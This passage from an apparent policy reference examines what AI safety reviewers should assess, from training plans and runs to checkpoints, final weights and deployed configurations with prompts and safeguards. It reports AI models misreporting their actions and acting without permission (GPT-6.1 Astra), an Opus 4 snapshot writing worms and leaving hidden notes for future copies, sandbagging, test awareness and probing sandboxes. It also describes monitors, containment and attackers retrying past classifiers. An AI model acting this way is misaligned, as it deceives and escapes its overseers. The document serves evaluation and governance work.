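The model plan from earlier in this reference, with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, would use $9.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is almost ten times the European threshold but 4% below the American one, so whether the plan crosses the line depends on which threshold applies. Training on two trillion more tokens would raise the total to about $1.01 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, just above the American threshold, but 5% more text is unlikely to make a harmless model dangerous.

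Training compute is a reasonable way to decide which plans to review, but it gives a reviewer little basis for judging them. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and chose it because providers can estimate it easily. The legal analysis describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. It also warns that better algorithms may let developers build highly capable models below the threshold.

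### What a plan can predict

A plan does support one good forecast. When developers train a series of small models, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. They can fit a scaling law to those runs, often of roughly this form:

$$L(C) \approx E + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on text the model has not seen, $C$ is training compute, $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the small runs. If $b$ is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above $E$. A developer can use the curve to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

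A safety reviewer also wants to know things such as whether the model will be able to break into a company's network. This is hard to predict from the loss, which is an average over every token in a large body of text, because very few of those tokens have anything to do with hacking. Long tasks make prediction harder. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 60%. A modest, steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. To forecast it, a reviewer would have to know in advance which steps matter and how reliably the future model will perform each one.

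OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said much the same about his own company's forecasts. In a November 2026 essay, he wrote that developers should expect "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and added, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the average loss per token. If Pachocki means natural logarithms, a model in his range gives the correct next token a typical probability of about one half.

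Pachocki nevertheless wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them would cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* takes up the idea and calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". Such a limit would be practical because engineers can measure perplexity throughout a run and could stop at a chosen value without predicting which abilities the model would gain beyond it. Unlike a compute threshold, it would also account for better algorithms, because a model that learns more from the same compute would reach the limit sooner.

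The measure has serious flaws, though. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300, but the first divides it into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,950. The loss per token is 1.0 for the first and 0.67 for the second, so a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second developer. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this problem, as long as both developers used the same test text.

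Other flaws in perplexity as a measure are harder to fix. According to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer can add such abilities after pre-training with little compute. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders cannot verify the values because they come from its internal code.

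A model's conduct is even harder to predict than its ability. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more often dishonest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more often went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about the decision. Presumably nobody had planned for a less honest model, and OpenAI discovered the problem through testing. OpenAI hopes to make later GPT-6 models by putting the same base model through further reinforcement learning, and expects them to behave better, so approving a pre-training plan would not settle how the finished model behaves.

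### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a different kind of review that depends less on forecasting the finished model. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats this as an "aspirational north star" because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

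Safety cases usually concern a system that someone is about to deploy, as in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). OpenAI's version would address whether the training run itself can safely continue, with the company's own computers as the context.

The fullest account of the guidelines' contents comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The technical part of a case would have three components:

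- **Alignment training.** Staff and automated tools would look for flawed tasks and scoring procedures that a model could exploit to earn a high score without doing the work. They would also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour accordingly.
- **Containment.** The developer would harden both the sandbox in which the model acts and the research systems around it, and would attack them continuously to find weaknesses. It would keep tamper-proof records of agents' interactions in training, evaluation and internal use.
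- **Monitoring.** Monitors would have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

A reviewer can judge much of this without knowing what the model will become. Thezvi's outline of the guidelines includes a rule against training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If a scoring procedure penalises incriminating reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out, making monitors that read the reasoning less useful. An auditor with the training code could check whether a developer followed this rule. Reactor applications assume a radioactive release. To assess containment, a reviewer could similarly assume that the model will try to escape and check whether the sandbox would stop it.

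The analogy makes sandboxes seem more reliable than they are, because a model, unlike radioactive gas, can look for software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how, after the Hugging Face incident, the company cut frontier training off from the live internet and had teams of its strongest models try to escape. The company concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October with additional safeguards. Three weeks later, according to Singh, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Under the September guidelines, a discovery that might invalidate the safety case should immediately trigger a plan for pausing every affected run.

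The judges would mostly be OpenAI executives. A colleague outside the group that wrote the case would first write a dissent, identifying flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team would have to respond. The case would then go to a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee could see the documents, and auditors would get enough access to check them. Thezvi would prefer to give vetoes to the board and technical staff too, so that veto power isn't limited to one level of management. The same post argues that an attempted breach should count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right for a review of training, because a blocked attempt gives the developer evidence about the model with little harm done.

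Some outsiders have begun to examine the evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), which receive internal material such as checkpoints, training data and source code, depending on the assessment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. One claim it will assess is that training did not incentivise the model to subvert its developers' intentions. Apollo needs the records of the training run to assess this, because a model that behaves well in tests might still have been rewarded for deception during training.

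Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information. The arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Under the published guidelines, none of the four can veto a run. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says governments should set shared safety bars for when development must slow or stop. Until they do, the company proposing the run also decides whether its safety case is good enough.

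### Plan and run against the five requirements

| Requirement | Training plan | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Partly: it can cover the process and its containment, but the weights don't exist yet | Partly: full logs show how the model came about, though not everything it can do |
| Fixed during review | Yes, until training starts | No while the run continues; yes once it ends and the developer seals the logs |
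| Identifiable | Yes, as a numbered version of a document | Yes as an event, but one run leaves many checkpoints |
| Predictive of safety-relevant behaviour | Good for loss, poor for particular abilities, poorer for conduct | Better, because transcripts and alerts show the model acting; still indirect evidence about the product |
| Subject to controlled change | Yes, if someone must approve departures from it | Possible, with stopping rules and approval to resume |

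The training plan does best on the requirements that any well-kept document can meet and worst on prediction, which is what a safety reviewer most needs from it. It describes an experiment better than it describes a product. A reviewer could reasonably approve a training run based on its containment, monitoring and stopping rules, but that approval would have no bearing on whether the developer may release the resulting model.

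The rule for controlling changes to a training run needs to differ from the one in aviation, because a freeze as strict as the FAA's freeze on an aircraft before its test could be dangerous. If monitors catch a model probing its sandbox, staff should be able to pause the run, repair the sandbox and return to an earlier checkpoint without waiting for permission. They should need approval to resume, because the reviewer's original judgement was about a sandbox that turned out to be flawed.

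## Reviewing a checkpoint or the final weights

A model's weights change throughout training, so a reviewer who wants a fixed version could ask for a checkpoint saved partway through, or wait for the final weights that the developer intends to release.

### A file with a fingerprint

Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released for download in April 2025, has 402 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). At two bytes per parameter, its weights file takes up about 804 gigabytes. A regulator could store a copy on one hard drive, keep it in a safe, and test the model again years later.

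A reviewer can identify the file with a cryptographic hash. A function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Identical files always give the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a different one. Nobody is known to have found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An approval could therefore name the weights it covers in one line of text. A developer could also send a regulator the hash before handing over the weights, and the regulator could later check that the file it received matches.

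Reviewers can identify a weights file more precisely than any physical product, because they can check whether two copies match in every bit. An inspector who checks an aircraft part against its drawing has to allow for tolerances, because no two parts are exactly alike.

Any change to a file of weights changes its hash, so a reviewer cannot use the hash to judge how much the model's behavior has changed. The hash changes if a developer rounds every weight to a shorter number format, even though the model may behave almost as before. It also changes if the developer trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A hash identifies only the file it was computed from, so a reviewer needs other methods to confirm that a company's servers are running that file.

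### Inferring behaviour from tests

The reviewer still can't read the file as an engineer reads a drawing. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company's report on its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, says that early candidate versions of Opus 4 were too willing to follow system prompts that asked for harmful behaviour, such as planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic largely fixed this with several rounds of changes to the training, including restoring a relevant dataset that it had accidentally left out.

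A weights file contains nothing like the list of drawings in a type design. If a dataset is left out of training, the file's size and layout stay the same, so staff have to detect the omission from the training records or the model's behavior.

Although Anthropic had full access to the weights, it relied mainly on the model's behaviour. It interviewed the model, placed it in simulated scenarios and reviewed what it had done during reinforcement learning. The assessment did not use most of the interpretability tools that the company expects to matter in future audits. An outside reviewer with less time and less knowledge of the model would presumably rely even more on behavioural tests.

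Tests are weaker evidence if the model recognises them, and sealing the weights file doesn't solve this problem. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals the developer doesn't share. Its *Scheming research* page reports evidence that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed, and strong evidence that it could tell when it was being evaluated. In May 2026, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of such awareness Apollo had observed so far.

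### Early or late

If a reviewer tests an early checkpoint, the developer has time to retrain the model, add safeguards or cancel the release. But the developer may also post-train the model for months after the review, and the results will then apply to a version that customers don't receive.

The final weights are the right thing to review, but they are ready only late in development. By then the developer has probably announced a release date, signed up partners and reserved computers to run the service, so acting on a bad result is expensive. A reviewer may also have only a few weeks, such as the 30 days in Executive Order 14409.

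A month before launch, a reviewer may not be able to examine the final weights because the developer may not have chosen them yet. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a developer typically finishes with several variants that do well on different tasks, and choosing the official one involves a compromise across many tests.

Anthropic evaluated snapshots of Opus 4 from various points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It generally repeated every evaluation on each snapshot. Some snapshots did better in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others in tests of hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic based its choice of safeguards on a report that included the scores from all the snapshots, not just the last one.

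This is a sensible way to judge capability. If one snapshot could do something dangerous, the developer has reason to suspect that the released model can do it too, perhaps after a little more training. It is less useful for judging conduct, because a late round of training can introduce a fault that no earlier snapshot had. It also requires testing the release candidates themselves, as Anthropic did. An outside reviewer who saw only early snapshots could not tell whether the released model was more capable than they were.

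### When the release differs from the version tested

The released version of OpenAI's o3 performed much worse on one benchmark than the preview version. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the preview in December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that were easier for people than for AI models at the time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the model scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times as much computation.

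OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a reliable score.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The company had tuned the release for chat and product use, added image processing, and not trained it directly on ARC-AGI data, while the preview had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Customers also couldn't buy as much computation per question as the preview had used. The published scores don't show how much of the drop from preview to release came from the different weights and how much from the reduced computation. A safety reviewer who relied on the preview would at least have erred on the side of caution, because it made the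 release look more capable than it was.

Meta submitted a nonstandard version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, where it ranked second. LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard on which visitors enter a prompt and vote for one of two anonymous answers. The Decoder reports that the standard version later ranked 32nd, but cautions that the differences between scores were often marginal.

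In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model it submitted was customised to appeal to human voters. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also reproduces, attributed the leaderboard score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", but readers couldn't have known from those words how differently the two versions would perform. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the models, now advises readers to check that the system on a leaderboard exactly matches the released checkpoint. If LMArena had published a hash of the weights behind the score, anyone who downloaded the released model could have made that check on the first day.

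Choosing among versions can distort a result. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for the rival developer Cohere, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before the Llama 4 launch. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals were about 20 points either side, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap.

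A developer that tests many variants and publishes the best score benefits from this randomness. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about 10 points, roughly what those intervals imply. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. The same bias is much less of a problem when a reviewer takes the most dangerous result from several snapshots, because overstating the danger makes the reviewer more cautious.

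### Claude Opus 4 and the early snapshot

Anthropic hired Apollo to look for sabotage and deception in an early snapshot of Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot inside or outside the company.

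Anthropic attributed the results largely, but not entirely, to the snapshot's excessive obedience to harmful system prompts, a problem it had not yet fixed. In most of the scenarios, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none of them used a normal assistant's prompt. Anthropic then changed the training and released the final model without results from the same tests. It judged from similar scenarios in its own automated audits that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

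The early test served its purpose by finding a severe problem while Anthropic could still fix it. But Apollo's warning applies to a snapshot that customers never received, and Apollo published no finding on the model they did receive. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again for the final evaluation.

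*Notes on Claude 4 System Card* adds a stronger reason to repeat the test. When an audit finds many obvious problems, the auditors may have no time left for subtle ones, and may attribute them to the obvious cause. If excessive obedience accounted for most of what Apollo saw, other causes of deception would have been hard to notice. A second test would have been especially informative after the obedience was fixed, because those other causes would have been easier to find.

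Apollo Research's more recent entries are more precise about what it examined. It assessed a "near-final checkpoint" of GPT-5.4 and a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5. These labels are more useful than a product name, but Apollo doesn't explain in its list how anyone established that a checkpoint was representative. That would require comparing the checkpoint with the released model, which is difficult with small samples.

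### How many runs it takes to compare two checkpoints

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the difficulty because outsiders tested more than one version. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and released it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

METR, which measures what AI agents can do, tested an early version of Claude Mythos during a limited period in March. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours), according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time.

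The top of that interval is more than six times the bottom, so a later version could improve a good deal without producing a clearly different result. One of the method's main authors warned that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026). *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that the intervals would be too wide to separate Mythos from Anthropic's previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two checkpoints of Mythos would normally be even harder to separate.

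The UK's AISI tests models on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

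AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do.

The success rate doubled, but ten attempts per checkpoint are very few. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the two checkpoints were equally good, those nine successes would fall between them at random, and the probability that the older one would get exactly three is

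$$\frac{\binom{9}{3}\binom{11}{7}}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{27{,}720}{184{,}756} \approx 0.15.$$

Adding the probabilities of all the other splits in either direction that are no more likely than this one gives a p-value of about 0.37. Two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons. AISI's figures for this attack alone are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better.

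They are also weak evidence that the two are the same. Suppose the true success rates really are 30% and 60%. With ten attempts each, Fisher's test would detect the difference at the usual 5% level only about 12% of the time. The standard formula for the number of runs per checkpoint that gives an 80% chance of detecting it is

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

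where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average. With 0.3 and 0.6, it gives about 42 runs per checkpoint. Fisher's test is a little more conservative and would need nearly 50.

A developer could abuse a small sample. After a reviewer tested a checkpoint, the developer could train the model further, run ten attempts on the new version, and report "no statistically significant difference" from the checkpoint. Less testing would make this claim easier to make. With AISI's numbers, the claim would be true even though the measured success rate had doubled.

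A claim that two checkpoints are equivalent needs a different test. The developer and reviewer first have to agree on the largest difference that would not matter, and the developer then has to show that the true difference is smaller. If they choose 10 percentage points and both checkpoints truly succeed 30% of the time, the developer would need about 360 runs per checkpoint for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence at the usual 5% significance level. At AISI's full budget, those runs would use up to 36 billion tokens per checkpoint and establish equivalence on only one simulated attack. Anthropic's snapshots of Opus 4 had different strengths in different domains, so a match in one domain would not guarantee a match in the others.

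Reviewers can get more information from each run by counting the steps an agent completes. If they record only whether it finished, 31 steps and 2 steps both count as failures. They can also use many shorter tasks, provided that the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in the narrower suite on every attempt, so those tasks could not measure any further improvement.

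A few runs are enough to answer some safety questions, such as whether a model can carry out a given attack at all. The earlier checkpoint had failed to complete AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", but the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, which changed the answer for that attack. Even one success shows that a model can do something, whatever its average success rate. Failure is much less informative, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten attempts in a row about 6% of the time.

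### Checkpoint and final weights against the five requirements

| Requirement | Checkpoint from during training | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Partly: omits later training, and also prompts, tools and separate safeguards | Partly: omits prompts, tools and separate safeguards |
| Fixed during review | Yes as a file, but the developer goes on training the model | Yes, once the developer has chosen a candidate and stopped training it |
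| Identifiable | Yes, by its hash | Yes, by its hash |
| Predictive of safety-relevant behaviour | Weak for the release, unless tests show that the two are close | Moderate, but only through tests, which the model may recognise |
| Subject to controlled change | No: the purpose of further training is to change it | Partly: a hash reveals any change but not its importance, and nobody controls copies that people have downloaded |

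Reviewing a checkpoint can catch problems early, but approval is better based on the final weights. A reviewer with limited time could run the full set of tests on a near-final checkpoint, then use the final weights to repeat the tests that gave worrying results and those most likely to be affected by the training in between. Each finding should include the hash of the file tested, so that nobody later mistakes a result about a checkpoint for a result about the release.

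## Reviewing the weights together with prompts, safeguards, tools and the product

A hash identifies a file of weights, but customers use the weights only as part of a configuration that also includes a system prompt, scaffold, safeguards and reasoning budget. A developer can change any of the other parts without changing the hash, and doing so can greatly change the model's behaviour.

### One model under two scaffolds

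ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two scaffolds. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condensed long conversations (a step called compaction) so that the model could reuse earlier work. The foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

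| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. At the same effort, switching from the Standard harness to the other one raised the score by about 36 points at the highest setting and 80 points at "low". Effort made a big difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the other, where scores were already close to the maximum. A reviewer therefore can't measure the effect of each part separately and add the effects together. More reasoning also didn't always help, since "none" beat "low" by about 18 points under the Standard harness.

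The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a misleading comparison spread after the launch. Many reports, including one of The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the lower score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement, but anyone who relied on the first comparison would have attributed some of the scaffold's effect to the new weights.

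OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much output.

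OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible and consistent with the foundation's later results for Astra. OpenAI already used the two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so the leaderboard showed a weaker configuration than the one customers had. The same thing could happen in a test of hacking ability, where a low score would falsely reassure a government.

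### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. They have identical weights, and Anthropic describes them in its system card as two configurations of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology, and will also have looser safeguards in cybersecurity once Anthropic extends its verification programme.

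Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a conversation) and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the results from both stages determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

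In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser and asked it to turn them into working exploits, with some of the browser's usual defences absent. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic published no such result for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers fired consistently on all its cyber capability tests, so it performed almost identically to the older Opus 4.8. Both products have the same weights hash, even though their ability to write exploits differs greatly.

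A system prompt also affects how often a model helps with harmful requests. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of responses did not help with the harm, compared with 99.53% on Anthropic's claude.ai website with a near-final version of the site's prompt. The share of harmful responses fell about elevenfold, which Anthropic attributes to the prompt's safety instructions. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose only slightly, from zero to 0.34%.

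Neither test included the real-time classifiers that run in the finished product, and the prompt differed slightly from the final one. Even a developer that labels its configurations carefully can end up testing one that nobody will use.

### The Grok prompt changes

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its Grok chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Twice in 2025 the bot began producing extremist material after someone changed the text or code around the model. The details come mostly from xAI, and outsiders had no way to check them fully.

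The first change took place at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), xAI said that someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's code review. Grok began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one about a picture of a dog. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok seemed to behave normally the next day. xAI restored the old prompt, promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing its system prompts.

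At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated software that ran before the model received a post, and the update accidentally added a set of old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok began praising Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's engineers removed instructions in turn to find out which ones mattered. They blamed three, which told Grok to tell it like it is and not fear offending the "politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep it engaging.

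xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, about 16 hours after the update. Its full statement, reproduced in *Groks instructies*, says that the cause was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using a Grok model was affected. A review that approved or condemned the weights would have been aimed at the wrong object.

The statement also describes how xAI tested its releases, first evaluating a new model by itself and then testing it end to end with the bot's prompt and tools. That is a sensible way to review a configuration, but the July update came later and apparently did not go through this review. Publishing the system prompt would not necessarily have exposed the problem either, because other software added the harmful lines. A record of a configuration needs to include the full text that reaches the model after all the surrounding code has run.

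Even that record may be incomplete. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that in April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment on xAI's servers.

Prompt changes can also repair a product quickly. In mid-July xAI changed Grok 4's system prompt because the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions about its own opinions, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). If the edit had required a month's review, users would have had the fault for another month.

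### With safeguards or without

A reviewer who has access to all the parts still has to choose which configuration to test. Testing the released configuration measures what users will get. A customer with an ordinary Fable 5.1 account gets about as much help with hacking as Opus 4.8 gives, so a review that reported only the Mythos scores would greatly overstate what that customer can do. Testing the parts together can also reveal faults that none of them has alone. For example, a careless prompt can make a harmless model abusive.

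The argument for removing the safeguards is that they may not stay in place. Someone who steals the weights has no reason to run the classifiers, and a jailbreak may get around them. The developer may also relax them. Fable 5.1, for example, lets any customer look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the previous version's classifiers blocked more often. Anthropic made the change to help defenders, who usually have the source code. The new version still blocks the same work on compiled programs.

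A test without safeguards, using the best available tools, gives a lower bound on what the weights can do, because somebody may build a better scaffold next year, though people sometimes treat it as an upper bound. Removing the safeguards also helps little if the tester's scaffold is poor. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so a tester with the generic scaffold would have underestimated even the ordinary product.

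Finding a good scaffold takes time, and outside reviewers have little of it. METR, for example, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself.

Trained refusals are harder to remove than classifiers because they are part of the weights. Mythos 5.1 refused enough of the biology and chemistry questions to distort some results, so Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot for several of them. That snapshot has different weights from the released model, and therefore a different hash. It still refused occasionally, and Anthropic thinks it may have had some other faults, such as overconfident plans, to a worse degree than the released model. Testing without safeguards can therefore mean testing a different model, and someone has to argue that it is close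 enough to the released one.

Testing the shipped configuration properly is also more work than sending it a list of bad requests. Attackers retry. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker can call the model 400 times, sees when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. If a safeguard misses each harmful attempt with probability $q$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

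$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.001$ and $n = 400$, that is about 33%, so a safeguard that stops 99.9% of single attempts would fail against about a third of such attackers. Real attackers learn from each block, which raises this chance, though a developer can lower it by banning suspicious accounts.

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the code requires testers to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match both what misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about such methods for models current in late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described tools, repeated attempts and other techniques, though OpenAI didn't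 specify which tests used some of them. The institute found no mention of such methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the ability or because the test failed to draw it out.

A reviewer of a highly capable model needs to test it both without safeguards and in the configuration that ships. The first test helps decide how securely the developer must store the weights and how strong the safeguards must be. The second shows whether the safeguards are that strong. A reviewer with time for only one should choose the test without safeguards if the possible harm is catastrophic, because the developer can't take back stolen weights but can strengthen a classifier later. The shipped configuration is the better choice for questions such as how a chatbot handles users in distress, where the prompt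 matters a great deal and theft hardly matters.

### Routing, memory and customers' prompts

Some products route requests among several models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, sends some requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its answers) to Opus 4.8. Reviewers of such a product need both sets of weights, the classifiers that choose between them, and the settings that control how readily the classifiers act. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a more capable fallback, Fable would become better at hacking without any change to its own weights.

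One set of weights can also serve several products. Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to check. Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, although few of them may use Mythos 5.1 directly. An approval of "Mythos 5.1 for vetted users" would have to specify whether these customers count as vetted users.

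When a product has memory, its behavior depends partly on how it has been used. If an assistant saves notes about its users, then after a few months it can answer the same question differently for two people who started on the same day, because the notes are part of the text the model receives. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Grok's July failure, when added instructions made the bot reinforce hateful leanings that users had already triggered in the same thread. Reviewers usually start with an empty memory. Testing with some realistic or hostile memories would help, but nobody can test in advance the memory that a particular user will build up over a year.

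Customers who use a model through the developer's API can write their own system prompts. Anthropic's figure of 94.67% applies when the customer writes none, and a badly chosen prompt could give a worse result. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that told it to say something it knew was false, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

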